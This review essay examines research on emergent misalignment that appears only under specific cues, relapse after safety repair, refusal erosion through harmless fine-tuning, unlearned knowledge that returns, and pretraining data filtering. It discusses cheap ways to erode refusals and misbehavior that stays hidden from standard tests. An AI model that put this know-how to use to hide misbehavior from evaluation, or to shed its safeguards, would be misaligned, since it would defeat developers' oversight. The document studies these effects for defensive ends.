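Dubiński and colleagues call their small-scale supervised experiments a toy setting. Every example in their insecure dataset had the same fault, and they knew in advance what cue to try. A real training set would probably contain fewer bad examples with less in common, which might weaken the link between cue and behavior. Testers would also have less idea what to look for.

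Other features of the setup are realistic. Companies assemble training data from many sources, each with its own format, so if one source is bad, its format can become a cue. Bad examples will usually make up a small part of the data, as in the mixing experiments. Developers also commonly finish with training on helpful and harmless conversations. In the Anthropic study, the same pattern appeared without anyone designing a cue.

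Prompt length could account for some of the effect. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the prompts in the standard test for emergent misalignment substantially changes the measured rate. The coding cue adds several lines to every question. Testing an equally long system prompt on another subject would show how much of the increase comes from length alone. Length is less likely to explain the fish recipe results, where the prompts differed by only a few words, although the rates there were also much lower.

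Even people who know a dataset well can miss a cue. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users requested for legitimate purposes, such as teaching, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, took GPT-4.1 models trained on the same data and asked them questions worded as preparation for a class. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none for the plain questions. With the class wording, only 0.3% of answers from GPT-4o models trained on the same data were misaligned, so the effect varies between models.

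Asking a repaired model how harmful it is may not reveal remaining misbehavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) had GPT-4.1 models of three sizes rate their own harmfulness. The ratings rose after training on wrong trivia answers or insecure code and fell again after re-alignment. If a repaired model still misbehaves under a cue, a low rating given without that cue could be as misleading as a good test result obtained without it.

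Measurements inside the model look more promising. Wang and colleagues tracked an internal feature that they associate with a toxic character. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, while the misalignment rate on ordinary questions was still 0%. They measured this after training on mixed data, so it isn't clear whether the feature would also reveal any effects of bad training that remain after a repair.

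Dubiński and colleagues suggest testing models in many more situations. They also mention SURF, a tool that uses the structure of the training data to search for unintended behavior. A developer with good records of the training data could use such a tool to choose which cues to test. A company that downloads a model from an unknown source would have to guess, because it has no such records.

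## Hysteresis and relapse in experiments with repeated cycles

A repair that takes little training is less useful if the bad behavior comes back quickly during later training or if every later repair is harder. Several experiments from 2026 put models through two or more rounds of training in opposite directions to test whether either happens.

Papers on this subject often run three effects together, although each needs its own measurement:

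| Effect | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | A model's history changes the result of its final training | Two models with different histories end up different after the same final training |
| Relapse | Bad behavior returns after a repair, under later training | The repaired model gets worse during later training, and by more than a model that never drifted |
| Re-exposure speed-up | A model relearns a suppressed behavior faster than it would learn it from scratch | From the same starting score, a model with earlier training in the behavior needs fewer steps |

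A repaired model can relapse without hysteresis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it refuses 95% of harmful requests, and that fine-tuning on harmless data lowers this to 80%. If the same fine-tuning also takes an undamaged copy from 95% to 80%, the earlier damage made no difference. If the undamaged copy only falls to 90%, ten of the fifteen lost points come from the repaired model's history. A developer can only tell these cases apart by training the undamaged copy too.

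The re-exposure speed-up is a form of hysteresis. It helps a developer if a model that has lost its refusals relearns them quickly, but it could also make a repaired model quickly relearn its old misbehavior.

### Learning the same behavior twice

Huang and colleagues, whose equation for fine-tuning predicts this speed-up, tested it by training models toward a behavior, then away from it, then toward it again. They did this in four settings:

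| Setting | Stages 1 and 3 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Unsafe answers |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful or incorrect advice | Correct advice |
| Film reviews, positive first | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
| Film reviews, negative first | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers left Qwen out of the safety setting because its developers had already included safety data in its training. Each experiment used three random seeds.

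A fair test of relearning needs models that start from the same score. Huang and colleagues therefore measured the score every 128 steps during stage 2 until it came close to its value before stage 1. They then checked every step in that stretch and started stage 3 from the step whose score matched best. They allowed a difference of 0.5 percentage points for safety and film reviews, and 3 points for misalignment.

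Models that had spent longer in stage 1 relearned faster in stage 3, in every setting and model tested. The paper shows this in training curves but doesn't report how many steps the earlier training saved.

A model that has lost its refusals keeps some benefit from its original safety training, which makes repair easier. This may be one reason why a handful of examples was enough in the most successful repair experiments. Training on harmful advice also has a lasting effect, which makes relapse easier. After training on correct advice had removed the misalignment, a few steps of training on harmful advice brought it back in full.

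The traces that Huang and colleagues found in Gemma's probabilities for its old safety answers also appeared in the other settings. With positive film reviews, the average log-probability per token of the stage 1 answers in one run was −3.00 before stage 1. After stage 1 and the reversal, it was −2.89 when stage 1 had lasted 128 steps and −2.87 when it had lasted 1,024, so 128 steps were enough to produce most of the trace left by 1,024. The pattern was less regular for misaligned advice, where the trace in the same run was slightly weaker after 1,024 steps than after 128.

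The misalignment result is also the most open to doubt. The test had only 44 questions, so a single answer changes the rate by 2.3 points, and a difference of 3 points still counted as a match. Small differences matter when misbehavior is rare because of the factor S(1 − S) in the researchers' equation. With everything else constant, a model that starts at 3% misalignment reaches 50% about a quarter sooner than one that starts at 1%. Part of the faster return could therefore come from leftover misalignment that the test was too small to detect. This is less of a problem for the safety test, which used 1,000 prompts, though its standard error can still be as high as 1.6 points.

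Stage 3 also used the same kind of data as stage 1, from the same source. This matches the situation of a developer who still has the original safety data. A company repairing another developer's model would have to use different data, and the head start might be smaller.

### Five rounds of damage and repair

Zhang, Li and colleagues found that, if anything, a model swings less easily between safe and harmful behavior after repeated cycles. One would expect the swings to get easier if earlier training always made relearning faster. They put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through five rounds, each with their 390 harmful examples followed by a repair. They used ORPO for both steps and merged each adapter into the weights before the next step.

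The experiment was repeated with three sets of repair data. With the set of 950 preference pairs, both harmful training and repair became less effective over the rounds, as harmful training produced fewer unsafe answers and each repair left more of them. The same happened with the swapped version of the harmful examples, in which the refusal is the preferred answer. These repairs didn't exactly reverse the damage, even though they used the same questions and answers as the harmful training.

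The set of 500 preference pairs, whose first repair had left 63% of answers unsafe, led to a worse outcome. In later rounds, neither erosion nor repair changed the model much, and the share of unsafe answers settled at about 77%, more than twice the original model's 35%. Waiting for the swings to die down would therefore be a bad plan for a developer with weak repair data.

Usefulness, measured as the average score on four ordinary tests, declined modestly over the five rounds with all three sets. The scores fell after harmful training and changed little after repair.

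These results are evidence of hysteresis, because the same harmful data and method had a different effect in a later round than in the first, but they don't show what caused the difference. Neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn after long training, which is called loss of plasticity. This could weaken the effect of both the harmful and the repair data, regardless of what the earlier rounds contained. The imitation part of ORPO could also be responsible. With the swapped data, the model practices both refusing and complying with the same questions, and may end up somewhere in between. Training a model for five rounds on repair data alone would help separate these explanations.

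The results don't necessarily contradict the re-exposure speed-up. Huang and colleagues measured how fast a model changes from a matched starting score, while Zhang, Li and colleagues measured where it ended up after a fixed amount of training. A model could start changing sooner and still change less by the end. The training also differed, since one group updated all the weights with supervised fine-tuning and the other trained adapters on preferences.

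Differences of two or three points between rounds should also be read cautiously, because the safety labels are imperfect. Three models voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and their verdict matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 200 answers. That is accurate enough to detect the first round's rise from 35% to 74%.

### Forty examples that seemed to repair a model for good

Rao and colleagues tested directly for hysteresis. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer, alternating between phases of risky answers and phases of safe ones. One series went from risky to safe to risky, and the other from safe to risky to safe. They used both a very small adapter and a larger one. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless general questions 50 times each and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers.

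In the series that began with risky advice, misalignment dropped quickly after 40 safe examples and stayed low even when the model was trained on risky advice again, so the drop seemed permanent. Taken at face value, this result would strongly favor repair, because a few dozen examples would both remove the misalignment and protect the model from the next round of bad data.

But the lasting protection depended on the safe answers being longer. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The paper doesn't establish why answer length had such a large effect.

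The paper is also inconsistent about what disappeared once lengths were matched. The abstract says it was mostly the rapid re-alignment. The results section instead reports that a repaired model could become misaligned again, and the caption of the matched-length plot still describes rapid re-alignment. The discussion contains both versions. They differ on whether 40 examples were never enough for a repair, as the abstract implies, or may have been enough for one that didn't last. The results section is closer to the data, so it is safer to rely on its finding that a repaired model could become misaligned again. How fast the repair works with matched lengths remains uncertain.

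Rao and colleagues also noticed that gradients were smaller during training on safe advice than on risky advice. They took this to mean that a misaligned model needs only weak updates to return to good behavior. If so, repair would be easier than damage. However, a difference in answer length could also explain the smaller gradients, since training usually averages the loss over the tokens in an answer, and an average over more tokens tends to vary less.

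The researchers also tried StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. A developer checking for relapse therefore has to test the behavior that originally went wrong.

### A lost capability that didn't return

Even if refusals recover fully after a detour in training, other abilities may not. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tested this by training Mistral-7B with DPO. The experiment measured capability rather than refusals, but it has the clearest design for showing hysteresis because both groups of models finish with the same training setting.

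The experiment varied β, the constant in the DPO formula. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01. Each group had five runs with different random seeds. Pollanen scored each model by the log-probability per token it assigned to a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, so a positive score means the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability per token.

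| Test | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The detour made the models worse at logic and at following a required format in all five seeds. The test closest to safety behavior measures whether a model resists false claims, such as the claim that the earth is flat. Scores on this test fell by the most points, but the drop varied too much between runs to be statistically significant.

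The main weakness is that the models on the detour also trained for twice as many steps, which could have caused the loss by itself. A group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have shown whether it did. The tests also had only three questions for logic, four for format and two for false claims. A separate run at β = 0.01 scored only +0.04 on logic, which differs from the five-run average by more than half the gap between the two paths.

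Pollanen describes the higher β as stronger alignment pressure and concludes that too much of it does lasting damage. This reading is doubtful, because in the usual derivation of DPO a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting copy. But the comparison of the two paths doesn't depend on this interpretation. It also fits the drop in general usefulness over the five rounds on Llama and the finding in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that a repair restored refusals but almost none of the model's lost knowledge.

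### Comparing relapse with an untreated model

The best controlled test of relapse comes from research on a fault other than safety drift. Language models often change a correct answer because the prompt contains a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of this training on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on 2,000 harmless instructions to see whether the improvement lasted.

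They defined relapse as the share of the improvement that a model loses:

relapse = (rate after further training − rate before it) / (original model's rate − rate before it)

The rate is how often a wrong hint makes the model abandon a correct answer it would otherwise give. The original Gemma's rate was 49.0%. The rise in the last column below is approximate and calculated from the other figures.

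| Consistency training matches | Rate after consistency training | Share of improvement lost | Rise in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output text | 11.6% | 18.7% | 7 points |
| Internal activity | 24.1% | 35.5% | 9 points |
| Attention patterns | 25.7% | 45.2% | 11 points |
| Frequency of the hinted answer | 9.1% | 26.9% | 11 points |

Most of the apparent relapse in these figures seems to be an effect that harmless fine-tuning has on any version of Gemma. Before running the test, Gupta, Zhang and Jin predicted that every method would lose at least a quarter of its improvement on Gemma, and three of the four did. But the same fine-tuning also made the original model follow hints more often, although it had no improvement to lose. When the researchers subtracted the original model's increase, the relapse of every Gemma model was within the random variation between seeds.

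The share of the improvement lost also depends on how large the improvement was. The rate rose by about 11 points both with matching attention patterns and with matching the frequency of the hinted answer. That rise is a 45% relapse for the first method and a 27% relapse for the second, only because the second had improved the model more. Comparisons of repair methods by this measure therefore need the plain rates as well.

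The correction was also large on Llama. The model trained on internal activity lost 62% of its improvement, or 16% after subtracting the general effect. All three seeds showed some remaining loss, but the interval included zero. Three seeds are too few to rule out some relapse beyond the general effect.

Subtracting percentage points isn't a perfect correction either. The original model started at 49% and the trained ones at 9% to 26%, and the same rise changes the odds more from a lower start. A rise from 10% to 20% more than doubles the odds of following a hint, while a rise from 49% to 59% increases them by only half. On a scale based on odds, Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that the methods ranked differently on Llama, which relapsed more after training on hint frequency than after training on internal activity. On kinds of hints that hadn't appeared in the consistency training, models trained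 with some methods also worsened by more than the original model did.

The control for a repaired model is a copy that never lost its safety behavior and has about the same refusal rate. Researchers would give both models the same later training, with several seeds each, and count only the difference between them as relapse due to the damage. If the repaired model is stricter than the original, as happened with the one-example repairs, they would have to report both starting rates and compare the changes on more than one scale.

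### Whether the results agree

Across the experiments, repair offered no lasting protection. Misalignment returned in the three-stage experiments, in the five rounds on Llama and, once the lengths matched, in Qwen. The only result that suggested a permanent repair was caused by a flaw in the data.

Results conflict on whether a model's history makes the next change easier or harder. The three-stage experiments suggest that it makes the change easier, the five-round experiment suggests that it makes it harder, and the consistency training study found no clear difference from an untreated model. The results probably differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes (speed, end point or relapse). The content of the later training may also matter. In the three-stage and five-round experiments, the later data directly trained the opposite behavior, while the consistency training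 study used harmless instructions, which is closer to what most developers do after a repair. History seemed to matter least in that study, but the fault it examined, following hints, is much milder than broad misalignment.

Measurement error could hide or create differences of the size at issue. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence for this kind of research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of model answers with different judges and slightly different cutoffs. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. This is a smaller problem within a single study, where one judge scores every round, than in comparisons between studies.

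The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless data. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.5% after training on crude toilet themes. A repaired model that shows 5% misalignment after unrelated fine-tuning may therefore be behaving no differently from an undamaged one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues also criticize studies of emergent misalignment for relying on about 50 test questions or fewer. This criticism applies to Huang and colleagues, who used 44 questions, and to Rao and colleagues, who used eight.

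All the models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and the experiments that report repeated runs used three to five seeds. The artificial data had long stretches of purely good or purely bad examples, whereas a real developer's data would usually be mixed. I have moderate confidence that earlier training leaves traces that can speed up relearning, since this effect appeared in four settings and grew with the length of the first stage. I have less confidence that repeated rounds weaken both sides, because that finding is based on one model and one training method.

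None of these experiments measured how many examples each successive repair needs to reach the same level of safety, which is the most important measure of how difficult repeated repair is. Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the amount of repair data fixed and let the level of safety vary. An experiment that instead repaired the model to the same level of safety in each round, and counted the examples needed, would show whether a model that takes ten examples to repair the first time still takes ten the fifth time.

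## Harmful knowledge and refusal machinery that remain in a repaired model

How much training a repair takes depends on what erosion leaves intact. If fine-tuning stops a model from refusing harmful requests but not from recognizing them, a repair only has to reconnect recognition to refusal. If the repair then restores refusals but leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place, a second erosion likewise has little to undo. Researchers have looked inside models for evidence of both.

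### The refusal signal after harmless fine-tuning

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that harmless fine-tuning mostly damages the last step of refusing. On this account, a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training then teaches it to route those representations to a refusal. Fine-tuning disturbs the routing near the output but leaves the representations mostly intact.

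The researchers first traced the refusal signal through the layers of a model that had received about 10,000 extra safety examples, before and after fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. They took the model's internal state at the position where its answer begins and converted it into token scores after each layer, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated a margin:

m = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any compliance token)

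In the safe model, the margin of refusal over compliance was positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive.

To find where the switch happens, the researchers used activation patching. They ran both models on the same harmful prompt, copied the internal state at one layer from one model (the donor) into the other, and measured how far the margin moved:

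effect = (margin after patching − margin before) / (donor's margin − margin before)

Copying the safe model's last-layer state into the eroded model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and copying in the other direction made the safe model's margin negative.

The 96.9% figure is weak evidence of where the damage was, because it would be close to 100% wherever the damage was. Only a rescaling and the output matrix come between the internal state after the last layer and the token scores, so copying that state transfers almost the whole result. The increase in the effect with depth is more informative. It means the eroded model's later layers tended to override a safe state copied into an earlier layer. But the patches covered only the first position of the answer, so later layers could still use the eroded model's internal states from the prompt. A weak effect from an early patch therefore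 doesn't prove that the early layers were undamaged.

Starting an eroded model's answer with "I'm sorry" made attacks succeed less often, which also supports the routing account. Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.85% (a relative drop of 59%) in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% (a relative drop of 96%) in the one with about 10,000. Safety training probably explains some of this effect, since the relative drop was larger in the model with more of it. However, a model without any safety training might also refuse, because a refusal is a natural way to continue after an apology. Running the same test on such a model would show how much of the drop comes from safety training.

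The account also relies on a measure of how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. For 100 harmful requests, the researchers computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal. For each block of weights, they averaged g·gᵀ over the requests and took the largest eigenvalue as the block's sharpness. Extra safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, while it fell further in most middle layers. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the sharpness of that ability only 1.2-fold.

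Some of this may only reflect how often the model refuses. In the single-token case, the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − q as the probability q of refusing approaches 1, and sharpness depends on the square of the gradient. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 would by itself cut sharpness a hundredfold. But this doesn't easily explain why sharpness rose only near the output, so the location of the change is better evidence for the account than its size.

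The routing account fits early damage best. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the models had also lost general knowledge, which the researchers consider a sign of broader forgetting. The damage may be elsewhere in other models, since Chhabra and colleagues traced the weakened refusal signal in a medical Llama-2 model to its early layers. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* independently supports the more general point that recognition can outlast refusal, which is the finding its title describes.

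### Why one refusal can stand in for many

If a repair only has to reconnect refusals, different safety examples should require nearly the same weight change. Zhang, He and colleagues examined this to explain why a single refusal had repaired their models.

For each weight matrix, the gradient of the loss on a safety example is also a matrix, G. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces,

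G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each pair of vectors u and v gives a direction of change and σ gives its strength, with the strongest first. The share of the gradient that lies in the first k directions is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σ²)

A gradient has low rank if a small k already gives a share close to 1.

| Directions kept | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
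| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Twenty directions is very few for matrices that have thousands, but short texts give low-rank gradients on any subject. Each token adds at most one direction to a matrix's gradient, so a 50-token text can use at most 50. These ratios are all for safety gradients, and the same calculation for short cooking questions would show whether safety gradients are different.

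The more important question is whether one example points the same way as many. Zhang, He and colleagues compared the directions U from one refusal with the directions Ū from the average gradient over their 256 safety examples:

overlap = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / (smaller of the two ranks)

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set contains the other. For three general refusals in four models, it was between 0.75 and 0.94. These values mean less if the sets contain many directions, because larger sets overlap more by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random sets of 20 directions would overlap by about 0.005. If the average gradient used 2,000 directions, chance would give about 0.5, and the formula doesn't limit how many directions the gradient can use.

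Writing the repair direction directly into the weights gave better evidence. The researchers conclude that the 20 strongest directions of a safety gradient are enough to restore safety to its earlier level, though their appendix shows refusals nearly matching that level with 50. Both numbers are very small compared with the size of the matrices. Refusals written by several models also worked about equally well when each was used as the single repair example, which suggests that the meaning of a refusal matters more than its wording.

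Zhang, He and colleagues also prove a result about how fast such a repair converges. It makes three assumptions about the loss L on the safety data, whose lowest possible value is L*:

- Near the current weights, a matrix H bounds the curvature of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is at most ℓ, and its effective rank (the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest) is at most r.
- The loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*). In words, the slope stays steep as long as the loss is well above its minimum, so training can't get stuck on a plateau.
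- The step size η is at most 1/(ℓr).

Each step then multiplies the excess loss L − L* by at most 1 − μη. With the largest allowed step, reducing the excess loss to ε takes on the order of

r · (ℓ/μ) · log( (L₀ − L*) / ε )

steps, where L₀ is the loss at the start. The number of parameters doesn't appear, which fits the finding that Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters recovered in about the same number of updates.

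However, the theorem doesn't show that low rank makes repair fast. Under the same assumptions, the textbook bound for gradient descent with a step size of 1/ℓ is only about (ℓ/μ) · log((L₀ − L*)/ε) steps, which is smaller by a factor of r and also doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With invented values of r = 20 and ℓ/μ = 5, cutting the excess loss by 99% would take about 460 steps according to the theorem and 21 according to the textbook bound, while the actual repairs took ten.

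The proof also does not depend on the example being a refusal, so if the loss on harmful answers meets the same assumptions, erosion converges just as fast as repair. Zhang, He and colleagues describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to the harmful ones, so repair and erosion may both occur along the same few directions.

### Knowledge that refusal tests can't detect

Retained capability is harmful knowledge or skill that stays in a model's weights after a repair restores its refusals. The repairs in the earlier experiments didn't try to remove it. Most of their safety examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and a model can learn to refuse without losing any knowledge. In 2023, Jain and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, a view that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote at the start of *Deep Ignorance*.

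A refusal test gives the same result whether a model withholds harmful knowledge or lacks it. In a hypothetical example, two models each refuse 99 of 100 questions about a dangerous subject, so each has an attack success rate of at most 1%. Without refusals, one would answer 80 of the questions correctly and the other would do no better than guessing. Only a test of the knowledge itself, or of how quickly each model can regain it, would tell them apart.

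The harmful knowledge in a repaired model was usually already in the original safety-trained model. Even a perfect repair therefore returns the model to its original state, in which a few examples could erode its refusals.

Some results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggest that newly trained refusals are no more resistant to fine-tuning than old ones. Fine-tuning the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate to 75.4%. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was 85.7% for a version first trained on 256 extra safety examples and 59.6% for one first trained on about 10,000. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both versions with extra safety training ended up somewhat less safe than the released model after this fine-tuning. These models hadn't drifted before the extra safety training, so they aren't repaired models, but they had just been trained on the same kind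 of data that a repair uses.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning is training that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model instead of teaching it to refuse. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines success as behaving like a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Ideally, neither model should recover the missing content when a developer later fine-tunes it on harmless data.

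*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that a low score on a knowledge test right after unlearning can reflect suppression rather than lasting removal. Researchers therefore also run relearning tests, in which they train the model a little further and measure how much of the knowledge comes back.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes one such test, which separates relearning from ordinary learning. The researchers used five common methods to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget part of a dataset. They then fine-tuned it on a small portion of the forgotten items and tested it on the others. The model recovered many items that weren't in the new training data, so much of the information about them had probably survived in the weights. In most of the unlearned models, forgotten knowledge returned even after harmless training.

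Results for hazardous knowledge are similar. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods in its comparison prevented relearning once the researchers tried enough training settings. The result counts less against the methods that don't claim to resist relearning, but a developer still can't rely on them to keep knowledge out.

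The equation of Huang and colleagues may explain why unlearned knowledge can return. If the acceptable answers are those that don't reveal the knowledge, unlearning raises their total probability, S, but may leave the relative probabilities of the revealing answers, b, unchanged. The knowledge then remains in b, although the revealing answers have a low total probability. Training on loosely related harmless data can bring the knowledge back if it happens to raise the scores of revealing answers more than those of the others. Huang and colleagues limit this account to knowledge gained in fine-tuning, because their assumption of a stable kernel doesn't cover pretraining. A model would normally learn most of its biology or chemistry in pretraining, so the explanation doesn't cover the case that matters most for misuse.

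### Models that never learned the material

If retained knowledge makes relearning fast, a model that never had the knowledge should take much longer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The stronger filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering didn't harm the models' general abilities, and the filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter of two tests of threat-related knowledge.

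The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Training had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps at most. The test with harmless data is more relevant to ordinary drift. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores, because those models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

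Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with unlearning, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents from the training data or only the medical words and phrases within documents. They also applied RMU to an ordinary model. RMU is a 2024 unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject toward a random direction. They then trained all the models on medical articles until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

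At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than the model with filtered documents and 13 times fewer than the one with individual words removed. The unlearned model looked safest at first because it was by far the worst at predicting medical text, but it improved almost at once. A test before any further training would have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

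*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a method that suppresses medical knowledge throughout pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed to match an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
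|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest model caught up about 20 times more slowly with suppression during pretraining than with filtering alone, and it lost little general ability. Still, the 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining text.

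Filtering alone looks surprisingly weak here. The largest filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted relearning for 300 million. Their models were larger, but the difference in what the two studies measured probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which it can improve by learning medical vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models caught up on articles but still trailed the filtered ones on medical questions at the end of training, so "recovered" can describe very different amounts of knowledge.

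In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard, which withstood 300 million tokens of training, would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable data are available. In their own experiments, they kept viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost performance cost about $80 at most, though the cost rose with model size. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 to erode GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Filtering may therefore raise the price several hundredfold, but almost anyone with the data and the skill could still afford it.

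O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering also doesn't stop a model from using harmful information in its prompt. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't repair a finished model. But losing refusals does less harm in a filtered model, because it has less harmful knowledge to reveal.

A model may not need to know about a danger to learn to refuse to discuss it, so filtered models are not necessarily hard to repair. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models trained on filtered data were also poor at telling one medical specialty from another,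 so a developer could probably teach them to refuse questions about a whole field, but not to refuse only the dangerous ones.

Other methods let a model learn the material but keep it where developers can remove it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that confines a subject to designated parameters, which requires some extra computation. The researchers found that this method, unlike conventional unlearning, withstood later fine-tuning on that subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into certain subnetworks and then deletes them. The models also lost some knowledge of neighboring subjects.

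### Suppressed and reactivated traits

A model can be malicious about any subject, so a filter can't remove malice the way it removes facts about one subject. Wang and colleagues looked for such traits in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, with 64 active for each token. They compared the features' activity before and after training on bad advice, then took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested each by adding it to the model's internal activity.

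Adding the feature for a toxic character made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The researchers found the feature with an autoencoder trained on the model as it was before any chat training, which supports their view that the malicious character dates from pretraining. This also suggests the character may be easy to bring out again after a repair.

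Training on bad advice also weakens good traits. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. Several involved answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is especially active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's answers. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all of the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of their answers incoherent. None of the weights changed, so the misaligned models still had what they needed to act as a helpful assistant, much as the eroded Llama models could still complete a refusal.

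Adjusting the misaligned features could make a model more or less misaligned, but turning down many of the helpful ones did little to misalign the original GPT-4o. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned features drive misalignment and the helpful ones protect against it. This suggests that a repair could work by weakening the bad character or by restoring the assistant.

A repair that mostly restored the assistant might still leave the bad character stronger than it was in the original model, so that a cue could bring it out. That would fit two findings. One of Wang and colleagues' re-aligned models still wrote insecure code, and Dubiński and colleagues found misbehavior in response to a coding cue. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by measuring the assistant and bad-character features in the original, misaligned and repaired models.

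### What internal evidence can establish about values

A model's values, in the ordinary sense of the word, would affect its choices in many situations, including ones no developer thought to test. Measurements of refusal cover much less, and the refusal margin compares only a few words at the first position of an answer to a harmful request. A model could produce the same margin because it avoids causing harm, because it imitates its training data, or because it expects developers to retrain it if it complies. We couldn't tell from a fully restored margin which of these explanations was true before the erosion or is true after the repair.

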